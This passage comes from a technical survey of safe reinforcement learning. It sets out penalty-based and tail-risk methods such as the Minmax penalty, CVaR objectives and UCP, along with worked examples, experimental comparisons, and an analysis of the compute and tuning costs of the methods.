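Part (ii) is false. If the goal and the unsafe state swap places in the chain and p = 0, the goal is one move away and the unsafe state is two. D and C are still 2 and 1, and the bound is still −2. With the weaker reward of −1 for the unsafe state, going to the goal gives a return of −1 and going to the unsafe state gives −2. The optimal policy is safe because the shortest route was already safe, and it would remain safe with no special penalty.

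The original chain also contradicts part (ii) as soon as chance is involved. Reaching the goal through s2 takes one move and then 1/(1 − p) more on average. When p is below one half, the agent therefore prefers a1 whenever the reward for entering s1 is below −(1 + 1/(1 − p)). D is still 2 and C is 1 − 2p, which gives these figures:

| p | Reward actually needed | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below −2 | −2 |
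| 0.1 | below −2.11 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | below −2.33 | −4 |
| 0.4 | below −2.67 | −10 |

With p = 0.25, a reward of −3 is weaker than the bound, yet the optimal policy is safe. Part (ii) is also false if read as a claim that some set of rewards would make the optimal policy unsafe. If the other rewards can take any values between −1 and 0, the least favourable set requires a reward below −2.83, so −3 is always enough. The error in the proof is that it changes the sign of one term without justification.

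Part (i) still holds, so the formula gives a sufficient penalty but not the smallest one, and the penalty is very conservative when the outcome depends mostly on chance. In a later poster, also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) weakened the claim, stating only that D and C give a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty, and that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected.

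*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version, written for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. Its abstract describes the same rule, the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values, but does not repeat the claim of an exact threshold. It emphasises that the rule works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune, and it reports safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks.

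### PointGoal1-Hard

In their main 2023 experiment, Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and TRPO with the Minmax penalty over ten seeds. They used a harder version of PointGoal1, in which touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1.

The three baselines earned high returns but collided with hazards in a large share of episodes. Their episodes were short, which suggests they had learned to rush for the goal. Agents trained with the Minmax penalty failed far less often. They took longer routes and still reached the goal, but earned lower returns. In a simpler task with one large hazard, replacing up to half of the agent's actions with random ones made little difference to its failure rate or return.

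Plain TRPO's failures also show that ending the episode, even with a small penalty, may not deter an agent enough. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues did not try larger fixed penalties on this task, so the experiment does not show that the automatic choice of penalty is a good one. An agent penalised 10 or 50 for a collision might have done as well.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave the constrained baselines a cost limit of zero, the best setting they found. They also tried the usual limit of 25, but it never restricts the agent. The first collision ends the episode, so the episode's cost can hardly exceed 1.

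On the original PointGoal1, where the episode continues after a collision, TRPO with the Minmax penalty still had the lowest cost during training but struggled to earn reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that the theory does not cover this case.

A likely reason is that a larger penalty lowers the critic's value estimates, which in turn raises the penalty. Suppose that crossing a hazard takes ten steps and the penalty is 15 at each step. The critic learns that the states just before the hazard are worth about −150. V_MIN drops to that level, the penalty rises to over 150, and the same states are soon worth −1,500. When the first collision ends the episode, the agent can incur the penalty only once, so the penalty grows much more slowly. The rule therefore suits tasks that end with a fall or crash better than the standard Safety Gymnasium tasks. It also gives every unsafe state the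 same penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest weighting the penalty by how serious the harm is, but the designer would then have to choose the weights.

### What a penalty cannot do

A penalty teaches the agent only about harm that has already happened. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) shows this on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares, some of which are holes in the ice. When an ordinary learner was trained on data without any falls, its value estimates for stepping into a hole stayed at zero, and it overestimated the value of squares near the holes. No penalty would have helped, whatever its size, because the agent never incurred it. The paper's own method learned lower values near the holes from the same kind of data, but collecting that data requires an existing policy that never enters unsafe states. Without such a policy, even a very large penalty can only make accidents rarer after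 the first one has happened.

A designer who wants a particular level of cost must also find a suitable weight. Neither a fixed penalty per unsafe step nor a termination probability includes a cost limit. The Minmax penalty needs no tuning, but it always aims for the lowest possible risk rather than a chosen level. P3O does include the limit d and needs only a κ above λ*, but λ* changes with the task and the limit. On the scale of the best multipliers that Spoor and colleagues found for PointGoal1, a κ of 3 would be large enough for a limit of 25 but too small for a limit of 10. The agent would exceed the stricter limit, and nothing during training would show that κ was the cause. Adjusting λ during training removes the need to guess, but brings back the oscillations of the Lagrangian method.

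## Objectives that penalise tail risk

Most of the penalties in the previous section depend on the agent's average cost, so they treat route A, which costs 100 in one episode out of twenty, the same as route B, which always costs 5. Jiang and colleagues' penalty distinguishes between them, but only because the designer supplies a cost limit for single episodes. A tail-risk objective needs no such limit. It is the expected return minus a weighted measure of how bad the costs can get, J_R − λ·Risk. The usual measures are the variance, an exponential average and CVaR.

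### Variance, exponential utility and CVaR

Let C be the total cost of an episode. The variance is the average squared distance of C from its mean. The exponential measure, which comes from the economic theory of exponential utility, is

$$\frac1k\log\mathbb E\big[e^{kC}\big].$$

When k is small, this is close to the mean plus k/2 times the variance. As k grows, it approaches the largest cost that can occur. CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. The table gives each measure for the three routes, whose returns are 10, 8 and 6. It also gives the values of λ for which route B has the highest score.

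| Risk term | A | B | C | λ for which B is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 0 | none |
| Variance | 475 | 0 | 0 | above 0.004 |
| Exponential, k = 0.01 | 8.2 | 5 | 0 | none |
| Exponential, k = 0.1 | 70.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.031 to 0.4 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0.044 to 0.4 |

With CVaR, route A scores 10 − 50λ, route B scores 8 − 5λ and route C scores 6. B beats A when λ is above about 0.044 (45λ > 2) and beats C when λ is below 0.4 (5λ < 2). Between these values, the agent accepts a small certain cost to avoid a rare large one, which it never does with a weight on mean cost.

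The choice of α or k matters as much as the choice of λ. When CVaR is taken over the worst half of episodes, route A's CVaR is only 10, and B is never the single best route. B is also never the single best route under the exponential measure at k = 0.01, which is too mild to outweigh A's higher return.

Variance measures spread, not harm, so it cannot replace a penalty on cost. Routes B and C both have zero variance, and this would be true even if B always cost 500. A variance penalty can also penalise improvements. If route B cost nothing in one episode out of ten, its variance would rise from 0 to 2.25, although no episode had become worse.

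The exponential measure never penalises an improvement. When it is the agent's only objective and there is no discounting, the agent also does not need to remember the cost so far. Because e^{k(x+y)} = e^{kx}e^{ky}, that cost scales the measure for every possible future by the same factor, so it does not affect which action is best. If the objective also includes the expected return, the factor scales the cost term but not the return, so the cost so far can change the best action. The measure's main drawback is that the largest costs dominate the average. If route A's rare cost were 10,000 instead of 100, then with k = 0.1 the program would have to calculate e^{1000}, which is too large for a computer's standard number format. Programmers can avoid this by working with logarithms, but the estimate would still depend almost entirely on whether the batch included a bad episode.

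### CVaR as an average with one extra number

CVaR looks harder to optimise than a mean because the agent must first know which episodes belong to the worst share. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this difficulty in 2000 with the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_t\Big\{\,t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;C-t)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best t is the cost that separates the worst share α of episodes from the rest. For route A with α = 0.1, this cost is 0, since 95% of episodes have zero cost. The formula gives 0 + 10 × (0.05 × 100) = 50, which is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. For route B, the best t is 5, and no episode costs more than that, so the result is also 5.

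Substituting the formula into the penalised objective gives

$$\max_{\pi,\,t}\;\mathbb E\Big[\text{return}-\lambda t-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(0,\;C-t)\Big].$$

For a fixed t, this is an ordinary average, so PPO can optimise it with an ordinary critic. It is also an excess-cost penalty like the one in the previous section, with weight κ = λ/α and a learned limit t. Each round of training has four steps.

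1. The agent runs a batch of episodes, with the cost so far as an extra input.
2. The program subtracts λ/α from the reward for each unit of cost beyond t.
3. PPO updates the actor and the critic as usual.
4. The program raises t if more than a share α of the episodes cost more than t, and lowers it if fewer did.

Choosing between the routes at random does not improve the score, although it was the best policy under a limit on mean cost. For any given t, a random mixture's score is the average of its routes' scores. Each route scores at least as well at its own best t as at the mixture's best t, so no mixture can beat the best single route.

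The agent can still settle on the wrong route, because the best policy depends on t and the best t depends on the policy. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, B is the best route, with a score of 7.5. But if t starts at 0, the agent loses 1 for every unit of cost, so A scores 5, B scores 3 and C scores 6. The agent then takes C, where every episode has zero cost, so t stays at 0. B scores higher than C only if t starts above 3.

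Starting t much higher also works if t changes slowly. At t = 80 the agent takes A, but fewer than 10% of episodes cost more than 80, so t falls. Once t is below 60, the agent switches to B, and t settles at 5. If the program instead set t directly to 0, the best value for A, the agent would switch to C and stay there.

### Optimised certainty equivalents

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend this approach to a large family of risk measures. An optimised certainty equivalent of a loss Z has the form

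$$\rho(Z)=\inf_t\big\{\,t+\mathbb E[g(Z-t)]\,\big\}.$$

Setting g(u) = max(0, u)/α gives CVaR, g(u) = (e^{ku} − 1)/k gives the exponential measure, and g(u) = u + (k/2)u² gives the mean plus k/2 times the variance. The quadratic function decreases when u is below −1/k, so a variance term can penalise an unusually low cost. Strictly, the theory excludes such functions. With any suitable g, the agent needs only one extra scalar for each risk measure.

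Their method limits risk instead of giving it a fixed weight. In the experiments, the agent maximises expected return while keeping the CVaR of some quantity v, such as its speed, below a threshold c. Written for costs, the reward at each step becomes

$$r+\lambda\Big(c-t-\frac1\alpha\max(0,\;v-t)\Big).$$

With α = 0.1, c = 2 and t = 1.5, a step at speed 1.4 adds 0.5λ to the reward, while a step at speed 1.8 subtracts 2.5λ. PPO trains the policy on this reward. The program then collects new experience, raises λ if the CVaR is above c, and adjusts t as in the loop above.

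Lee and colleagues prove that, for a fixed t, there is no duality gap if some policy stays strictly within the limit. If this condition also holds for every t in a region around the best value, the relaxed problem has the same solution as the original. A designer does not know that region in advance, so the starting value of t matters here too. The method provably converges, but only to an approximately stationary point, which may not be the best policy. With noisy samples, the bound on the number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁸ for a target error ε, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256.

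The method measures risk over single steps rather than whole episodes, so it can miss unsafe steps that are concentrated in a few episodes. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and discounting is negligible. Route A has 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of twenty, and route B has five in every episode. On both routes 0.5% of all steps are unsafe, so the CVaR over steps is the same, and a limit on that CVaR would not protect the agent from A's rare, very unsafe episodes.

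When v can only be 0 or 1, CVaR is little more than a rescaled mean. If a share p of steps is unsafe and p is below α, the CVaR is p/α, so keeping it below c is the same as keeping p below αc. In the navigation tasks, where v is binary, the CVaR constraint is therefore a stricter limit on the average of v. It does more in the speed-limit tasks, where v is a continuous speed and the method can penalise the fastest steps most heavily.

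Lee and colleagues trained Point robots on four level-1 navigation tasks, with a little random noise added to every action. The table compares their agents with plain PPO, which does not account for safety. Each figure is an average over the last ten episodes.

| Task | Steps | PPO: return / cost | CVaR constraint: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 5 million | 24.29 / 150.76 | 2.58 / 0 |
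| Circle | 5 million | 60.18 / 206.74 | 39.19 / 0 |
| Goal | 10 million | 21.89 / 45.09 | 13.56 / 0 |
| Push | 5 million | 0.93 / 38.48 | 2.42 / 0 |

The returns on Goal and Push are good for an agent with no recorded violations. Spoor and colleagues' PPO-Lag agents, trained for 35 million steps with a cost limit of 10, had returns of only 6.6 and 0.6 on these tasks. The implementations differ, but the comparison suggests the method can find useful policies with very few violations. On Button, however, the method lost almost all of its return.

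Ten episodes are too few to support a claim about rare events. An agent on route A has a 60% chance of incurring no cost in ten episodes, so a table like this one could show it as perfectly safe. Lee and colleagues also point out that other PPO-based methods in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark did not reach zero violations. But those methods had a cost limit of 25, so their training did not require zero violations.

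On the speed-limit tasks, t settled at the speed that separates the fastest share of steps from the rest, as the formula predicts. Training took up to 18 million steps, and the step sizes for λ and t needed some tuning. The method adds no network but needs more computation than an ordinary agent, because each change to λ or t requires training the policy further.

### Limiting the excess over a budget

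Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measure risk over whole episodes. Their method, UCP, maximises expected return subject to

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;C-b)\big]\le 0,$$

where b is a cost budget for each episode. The left-hand side is the same average excess that appears in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, but with a chosen budget in place of the learned t. Taken literally, the constraint allows no episode to exceed b. Since the excess can't be negative, λ could then only rise, so the program tolerates a small average excess.

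An agent that observes only its current state cannot in general find the best policy for such a constraint. Moghimi and Ávila Pires illustrate this with a single-state task in which the agent can, at each step, either collect 1 and continue or stop for good. It should collect as much as possible but no more than 1. An agent without memory has to use the same probabilities at every step. If it has to average 1, then with little discounting it continues about half the time, so it collects nothing in half of the episodes and more than 1 in a quarter. An agent that knows its running total can collect 1 and then stop.

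UCP therefore gives SAC an extra input: the total cost so far, minus the budget. Adding up undiscounted costs worked much better than the theory's discounted version, which divides the total by γ at every step. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode would grow to about 23,000 by the end, so the networks would have to learn from a huge range of inputs.

During training, each episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, and the program keeps a separate λ for each of a set of budgets. After training, a user can change the budget by changing the input, and can see how much extra return a looser budget would bring before choosing one.

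UCP also uses quantile critics, which predict the distribution of future cost so that the actor can estimate the expected excess for each action. Jiang and colleagues avoid a distributional critic by putting the penalty in the reward, but Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that Jiang's formula can penalise the whole accumulated cost at the moment the agent crosses the limit. If the limit is 5 and a step takes the total from 4 to 7, the agent loses 7κ at once, and an ordinary critic has to learn this jump. A critic trained on the combined reward also becomes out of date whenever κ changes. Training a separate ordinary critic to predict only the final excess would keep it from going out of date, but none of the versions in their ablation does this.

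### What the risk term adds to UCP

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared UCP with versions of PPO, SAC and TD3 that used Lagrangian updates, PID updates, early termination or a penalty based on the remaining budget. UCP matched or beat the best baseline on six speed-limit tasks and had clearly higher returns on all sixteen navigation tasks, with average costs below 25. On the speed-limit tasks they chose the best of four budgets after training, which gave UCP some advantage.

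The ablation on CarGoal1 shows how much of this success comes from the risk term. The agents had a budget of 25. There were five seeds with 1,000 test episodes each, enough to measure the tail reasonably well. "Random budgets" means that a single agent trained on many budgets.

| Constraint | Running cost as input | Random budgets | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
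|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | no | no | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Mean cost | yes | no | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Mean cost | yes | yes | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost | yes | no | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess cost (UCP) | yes | yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The excess-cost constraint greatly reduced the tail. The average excess over the budget, including episodes without any, was 0.29 × 23.1 ≈ 6.7 in the first row and 0.094 × 6.4 ≈ 0.6 for UCP. These figures also imply that the CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes, which is their average cost, was about 31 for UCP. It was at least 48 in the first row, because the worst 29% of episodes there already averaged 48.

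By the standard of a CMDP, however, the simplest agent did better than UCP, because its mean cost of 19.2 was within the limit and its return was 10% higher. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that the highest earlier return within the limit was 29.1 for methods with a learned model of the environment and 22.1 for methods without one. Their own Lagrangian agent reached 36.7 without a risk term, so UCP's advantage over published methods on this task comes from the base agent and its tuning, not from the risk term.

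Whether the extra tail protection is worth 10% of the return depends on how harm grows with the number of unsafe steps. If 48 unsafe steps are hardly worse than 25, it is not. If damage builds up until the robot fails, cutting the share of over-budget episodes from 29% to 9% could easily be worth more than the lost return. UCP without random budgets cut the share to 0.7%, but its return was even lower, and it needed a separate training run for each budget.

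One way to recover some return is to give UCP a separate budget for each kind of cost. CarGoal2 has costs for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With a budget of 15 for each, the agent had a return of 14.2 and a total cost of 12.5, while UCP with a single budget had a return of 12.5 and a total cost of 17.2. But the version with separate budgets needs a quantile critic and a multiplier for each kind of cost, so it is one of the structured methods.

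### Risk over possible environments

The agent may also face danger because its training environment differs from the real one. For instance, the real floor may be more slippery than the one in a robot's simulator. Many robust methods prepare for this by training an adversary, a second policy that disturbs the robot or changes its environment to make it fail. The adversary adds a network, and training can become unstable because the two policies learn against each other.

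*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) replaces the adversary with a risk measure over many possible transition models, each of which gives different probabilities for the next state. For each recorded step, the program samples several next states that these models might produce and evaluates them with the critics, then gives more weight to the bad outcomes when it calculates the critics' training targets.

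Suppose five equally likely models lead to predicted future costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. The mean is 4, but the cost critic learns the CVaR over the worst 40%, which is (4 + 8)/2 = 6. Now suppose an adversary can change the models' probabilities, but can raise each to at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times its original value. It would put a probability of 0.5 on each of the two worst models, which also gives an expected cost of 6. Queeney and Benosman prove an equivalence of this kind for a broad class of risk measures, so their agent gets the protection of a limited adversary without training one.

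The method collects data from only one training environment, and the agents performed robustly and safely in tests on altered versions of several continuous control tasks. The designer still has to choose a plausible range of models, and the agent has no particular protection against changes outside that range. The risk measure also doesn't account for randomness within a known environment. If route A has a mean cost of 5 under every model, the agent will treat it the same as route B.

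### An exponential objective for staying safe

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, apply an exponential objective to a hard constraint. Their agent must never enter an unsafe state, and its safety score is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log \Pr(\text{no unsafe state in }n\text{ steps}).$$

If the agent has a 1% chance of an accident at every step, its probability of surviving n steps is 0.99ⁿ, and the score is log 0.99 ≈ −0.01. A perfectly safe agent scores 0. The survival probability is a product over steps, so, like the exponential measure above, it can be written as the average of an exponential of a sum.

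Two controllers share the task. An emergency controller maximises the safety score, assuming that the regular controller will choose the worst action for safety. The regular controller minimises the average cost of the task, using transition probabilities that favour states from which the agent is likely to survive. The algorithm learns both with Q-learning, updating the emergency controller faster so that the regular one can treat it as nearly fixed.

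The convergence proof assumes that the agent can eventually get from any safe state to any other, whatever policy it follows. Without this assumption, a serious danger might not affect the score. For example, an agent might have a 50% chance of crashing on its first step and no risk afterwards. Its probability of surviving n steps is 0.5 for every n, and (1/n) log 0.5 tends to 0, which is the score of a perfectly safe agent. If every safe state leads back to every other, the agent faces the same danger repeatedly, so the danger does affect the score.

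Lin and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld of 25 squares, three of them unsafe, and on a simplified CarGoal task with a fixed layout, 169 safe states and one unsafe state. They compared it with two methods based on reachability critics, RCRL and RESPO, over 100 seeds. Their method had a violation probability of zero on both tasks. RCRL and RESPO violated the constraint often and were less likely to reach the goal. CarGoal does not satisfy the assumption about safe states, so the proof does not cover that result.

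These tests were also unusually favourable to a method that puts safety first. In both tasks the emergency controller chooses between "Normal" and "Shield", and Shield blocks every move into an unsafe state. A rule that always selected Shield would have had no violations either. All three methods could use Shield, so the experiment shows that RCRL and RESPO failed to learn to rely on it. But it is weak evidence of how the methods compare without a perfect filter. An ordinary Q-learner with a fixed penalty for unsafe states would also have been a useful baseline.

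The algorithm stores its estimates in tables with an entry for every combination of state, regular action and emergency action, so each CarGoal table needs 169 × 4 × 2 = 1,352 entries. A robot with continuous sensor readings would need neural networks instead, probably one for each controller and another for the survival estimates. The algorithm would then be a structured method.

### Learning from rare episodes

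Tail objectives depend on events that the agent seldom sees. The gradient of CVaR with respect to the actor's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\max(0,\;C-t)\sum_j\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)\Big].$$

Episodes with a cost of at most t contribute nothing to the gradient, and the factor 1/α scales up the contributions of the rest. With α = 0.1 and a batch of 20 episodes, about two episodes determine the whole gradient. To base each update on 20 relevant episodes, the agent would need batches of 200.

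Route A shows how noisy the estimates can be. Its true CVaR over the worst 10% is 50. In a batch of 20 episodes, the estimate is the average of the two worst, which is 0 in 36% of batches, 50 in 38% and 100 in 26%. When it is 0, the batch gives the agent no reason to avoid the route. The estimates are also slightly too low on average, at about 45. Even with 2,000 episodes, or 2 million steps, the standard deviation is about 5. Smaller values of α need even more data.

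Applying CVaR to the return instead of a separate cost creates another problem, because the agent then learns only from its worst episodes. If it discovers a much better strategy in 5% of its episodes, those episodes are not among the worst 10%, so they do not contribute to the gradient. An agent that maximises expected return minus the CVaR of cost mostly avoids this, because every episode still counts towards the expected return. But if the agent discovers a safer strategy by chance, the cost term does not directly reinforce those episodes.

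CVaR over whole episodes also depends on history, so the agent must track its cost so far, as it does with Jiang and colleagues' penalty. Applying CVaR at every step to the predicted cost from the next state removes the need for memory but can make the agent far too cautious. For example, taking the worst 10% at each of three consecutive steps can focus the agent on outcomes that occur once in a thousand episodes.

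Several remedies leave the networks almost unchanged. Including the running cost adds only one input. Lowering α gradually from 1 lets the agent learn from all its episodes before it concentrates on the worst. In a simulator, the designer can also start more episodes in dangerous conditions and give them less weight to correct for the oversampling. None of these remedies reduces the number of bad episodes the agent needs on a real machine.

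A distributional critic uses rare events more efficiently because it can learn from single steps and old experience, and can pass what it learns about a crash back to the states that led to it. This is why WCSAC and UCP use one. But a distributional critic is also larger and harder to train, and on Hou and colleagues' tasks a quantile critic did no better than reweighting the worst episodes. A world model could simulate extra bad episodes, but only after it has learned to predict them from the few real ones.

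## What the extra networks cost to train and tune

A distributional critic or a world model takes memory and computing time, but it can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. A simple penalty adds almost no computation to each training run, but the designer may have to train hundreds of agents to find the right weight. A fair comparison therefore needs separate figures for memory, training time, environment steps, the number of settings to search, and the time the trained agent takes to choose an action.

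The table lists the networks and settings of nine methods. The counts include paired reward critics as one network and exclude target networks, the slowly updated copies that some algorithms keep to stabilise training. The last column lists the settings each method adds for safety, apart from the cost limit. The Lagrangian rows follow the configuration of Spoor and colleagues, and the ensemble is BCPPO, from Hou and colleagues.

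| Method | Networks trained | Networks used after training | Safety settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed penalty | 2 | 1 | penalty weight |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 | starting λ, step size |
| PID-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 | starting λ, three gains, delay, smoothing, cap on λ |
| Cost-critic ensemble (BCPPO) | 8 | 1 | weight on disagreement, number of critics, share of samples per critic, three gains, cap on λ |
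| Linear safety layer | 2, plus 1 per safety signal | 1, plus 1 per signal | safety margin |
| Projection with a learned backup policy (PS2-RL) | 4 | 2 | length of the simulated recovery, size of the safe region, how fast the drone or vehicle may approach a limit, discount on slow recoveries |
| Recovery policy (Recovery RL) | 4 | 3 | risk threshold, discount on future risk |
| World model (SafeDreamer, planning at every step) | 8 | 7 | length and number of imagined sequences, planning rounds, number of sequences kept |
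| Diffusion policy (ALGD) | 8 | 1, run five times per action | weight ρ, temperature β, step size for λ, number and size of denoising steps |

The number of networks a method trains does not reliably predict how many it needs after training or how many settings it has. BCPPO trains twice as many networks as Recovery RL but needs only its actor after training, whereas Recovery RL still needs its safety critic and recovery policy. PID-Lagrangian has the same networks as PPO-Lagrangian but five more settings.

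### Memory

Take a robot with 60 sensor readings and two controls, like the Point robot on the Goal task. With two hidden layers of 512 units, the size that Spoor and colleagues used, a cost critic has

$$(60\times512+512)+(512\times512+512)+(512+1)=294{,}401$$

parameters. At four bytes each, they fill 1.2 MB. Training also stores a gradient and two running averages for each parameter, which brings the total to 4.7 MB. Each run used 13.8 GB of memory, about 3,000 times as much, so a few more critics of this size would make no practical difference.

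The width of the networks can affect the total number of parameters more than the number of networks does. BCPPO's five cost critics have hidden layers of 256 units, and for the same robot they would have about 411,000 parameters in total, only 40% more than the single critic above. The linear safety layer's network, with ten hidden units, would have 632 parameters.

Stored experience usually takes more memory than the networks. For this robot, one recorded step contains 125 numbers: two sets of sensor readings, an action, a reward, a cost and a marker for the end of the episode. A million such steps fill 500 MB. If the robot uses a camera instead, a million colour images of 64 × 64 pixels fill about 12 GB. Memory becomes a serious constraint mainly with very large networks, such as language models.

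### Training time

Each extra network needs its own updates, so the number of outputs can be a misleading measure of computation. Hou and colleagues note that BCPPO computes five cost predictions per step, compared with 32 for the quantile critic in their tests. But BCPPO uses a separate network for each prediction, while the quantile critic's 32 outputs share their hidden layers. If those layers also have 256 units, the quantile critic has about 90,000 parameters, so BCPPO's five networks do about 4.6 times as much arithmetic. Hou and colleagues do not claim that their method trains faster.

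Much of that arithmetic also had no effect on BCPPO's policy, because the disagreement penalty drops out when λ is zero. Averaged over 25 runs, λ was above zero in only 14.2% of the logged actor updates. Hopper had the highest share of any task, at 27.9%. In the remaining updates, the actor learned from reward alone, but the program still trained all five critics. Some of that training was useful, because the critics must be accurate when λ rises again.

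Yun and colleagues measured training times for PS2-RL on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The backup policy took 14 minutes to train for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the drone, and the task policy then took 4.35 and 12.75 hours. Training with the hand-designed backup policy took 3.97 and 12.54 hours, so learning the backup policy added about 15% to the total for the vehicle and 7% for the drone. The learned backup policy roughly halved the tracking error. The designer trains it only once, however many task policies use it.

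Adding two walls to the ceiling constraint raised the number of inequalities the drone's final layer had to satisfy from 110 to 312, but training took only 12.8% longer. The solver's work grows in proportion to the number of inequalities. A larger robot could slow training more, because the computation needed to work out how the simulated recovery depends on its starting state grows with the cube of the number of state variables. Yun and colleagues describe a method that would make it grow with the square instead, but they have not yet implemented it.

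Only the two versions of PS2-RL were timed, not the ordinary SAC agents in the same comparison. We therefore can't tell how many penalties between 1 and 1,000 one could test in the time PS2-RL took to train.

### Environment steps

Whether a world model saves time overall depends on how long each step of experience takes. Steps are fast in simulation, where Spoor and colleagues' agents needed about 23 core-hours on an ordinary processor for 35 million steps, including the network updates. At that rate, an agent that needs only 5 million steps saves about 20 core-hours, but training a world model and planning with it could easily take that long.

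A real robot cannot run faster than real time. At 50 actions per second, 35 million steps take eight days of continuous operation, while 5 million take 28 hours. Saving a week of robot time would by itself justify a lot of extra computing, and the agent would also do less harm by learning from fewer steps.

Methods that need a second policy may also need experience to train it. SafeExplorer's recovery policy, for example, fell thousands of times on Ant and Go1 before the main training began. This burden may be small for a designer who already has a simulator or a cautious policy, but a comparison that covers only the main training leaves it out.

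### A tuning budget

For simple methods, the largest cost is often the search for good settings. Suppose that a designer tries 25 values of a penalty weight on one task, with ten seeds for each. At 23 core-hours per run, the search takes

$$25\times10\times23=5{,}750\ \text{core-hours},$$

or 15 days on a 16-core computer. For a PID controller, five values of each of the three gains make 5³ = 125 combinations, so a full search takes

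$$125\times10\times23=28{,}750\ \text{core-hours},$$

or 75 days.

Now suppose that a structured method takes five times as long to train but works with its default settings. Ten seeds take 5 × 10 × 23 = 1,150 core-hours, a fifth of the cost of searching for the penalty weight. More generally, let the structured method take k times as long per run, and let the designer try m settings of it and n settings of the simple method. With the same number of seeds and similar hardware, the simple method costs more in total if

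$$n>km .$$

ALGD, the diffusion method, took almost three times as long to train as SAC, so k is about 3. If its default settings worked, it would take less training time than any simple method that needed more than three trials. But ALGD's results also depend on its weight ρ. If the designer has to try five values of ρ, ALGD takes about as much training time as 15 trials of the simple method.

A full search is also wasteful. The smoothed average cost fell as λ rose on all eight of Spoor and colleagues' tasks, so a designer can start with the middle value and move higher if the cost is above the limit or lower if it is below. Each trial halves the remaining range, so five trials are enough to choose among 25 values. With ten seeds per trial, this takes 1,150 core-hours, the same as the structured method in the example. Noise between seeds could lead the designer to discard the wrong half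 of the range, and a search over three PID gains cannot use this shortcut directly.

The ordinary Lagrangian method avoids most of the search by adjusting λ within each run. Ten seeds take 230 core-hours, one twenty-fifth as many as the full search over fixed weights. Spoor and colleagues used the same starting value and step size for λ on all eight tasks. With a cost limit of 25, the average cost ended between 19.9 and 27.8, slightly above the limit on some tasks.

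A search over fixed weights is useful when the designer has not yet chosen a cost limit. Its 250 runs produce agents with many different combinations of return and cost, so the designer can see how much return would be lost under each limit. With the Lagrangian method, the designer would need new runs for every limit. Mapping these combinations for eight tasks took 2,000 of Spoor and colleagues' 2,480 runs, or about 46,000 core-hours. If the limit is already known, however, most of the agents from the full search are useless.

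### Settings and design work in structured methods

Structured methods nearly always need the designer to choose some settings, although some of these matter less than they seem to. BCPPO's disagreement penalty has three: a weight β, and α and κ, which set the reference level c₀ in the option formula. That formula only supplies a constant, so all three adjust a single coefficient. With α = 0.95, for example, β = 0.15 and κ = 0.15 give the same updates as β = 0.104 and κ = 0. Trying five values of each setting would mean training 125 sets of agents to tune one coefficient, when a handful of values of β would be enough. Hou and colleagues used the same values for all tasks, but in shorter tests on Push, some other settings did better, with both a higher return and a lower CVaR.

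Theory can supply a setting that is far too cautious to use. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, adds a penalty for model uncertainty to its predicted costs. The safety proof sets the weight of this penalty to

$$\lambda_{\text{pessimism}}=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt n)\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where C̄ is at least the largest cost of a step, n is the number of state variables, β is the width of the model's error margin and σ is the size of the random noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 60, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is about 17,000. An uncertainty of just 0.01 in a single step would then add about 170 to the predicted cost. With a limit of 25, the cautious policy would take over immediately, and the agent would learn little. A designer can use a smaller weight, but then the proof no longer applies. SOOPER does not need a Lagrange multiplier, so in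 practice it replaces one sensitive weight with another.

Poorly chosen settings are less risky in PS2-RL than in a method with a fixed penalty, because PS2-RL's safety guarantee holds however well the task policy has learned. A poor learning rate can make the drone follow its path badly, but it will not make the drone hit the ceiling. With a fixed penalty, the same weight determines both safety and task performance, so a poor choice can make the agent dangerous.

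However, PS2-RL requires design work that its training times do not include. For the drone, Yun and colleagues calculated a hovering controller and a region in which it would never reach the motors' limits. They also assembled four groups of starting states for training the backup policy, including states just below the ceiling and states underneath the top of the loop, which lies above the ceiling. To add the two walls, they had to calculate a new controller and safe region, add starting states near the walls, and train both policies again. An engineer who can do this work will probably consider the extra computing time minor.

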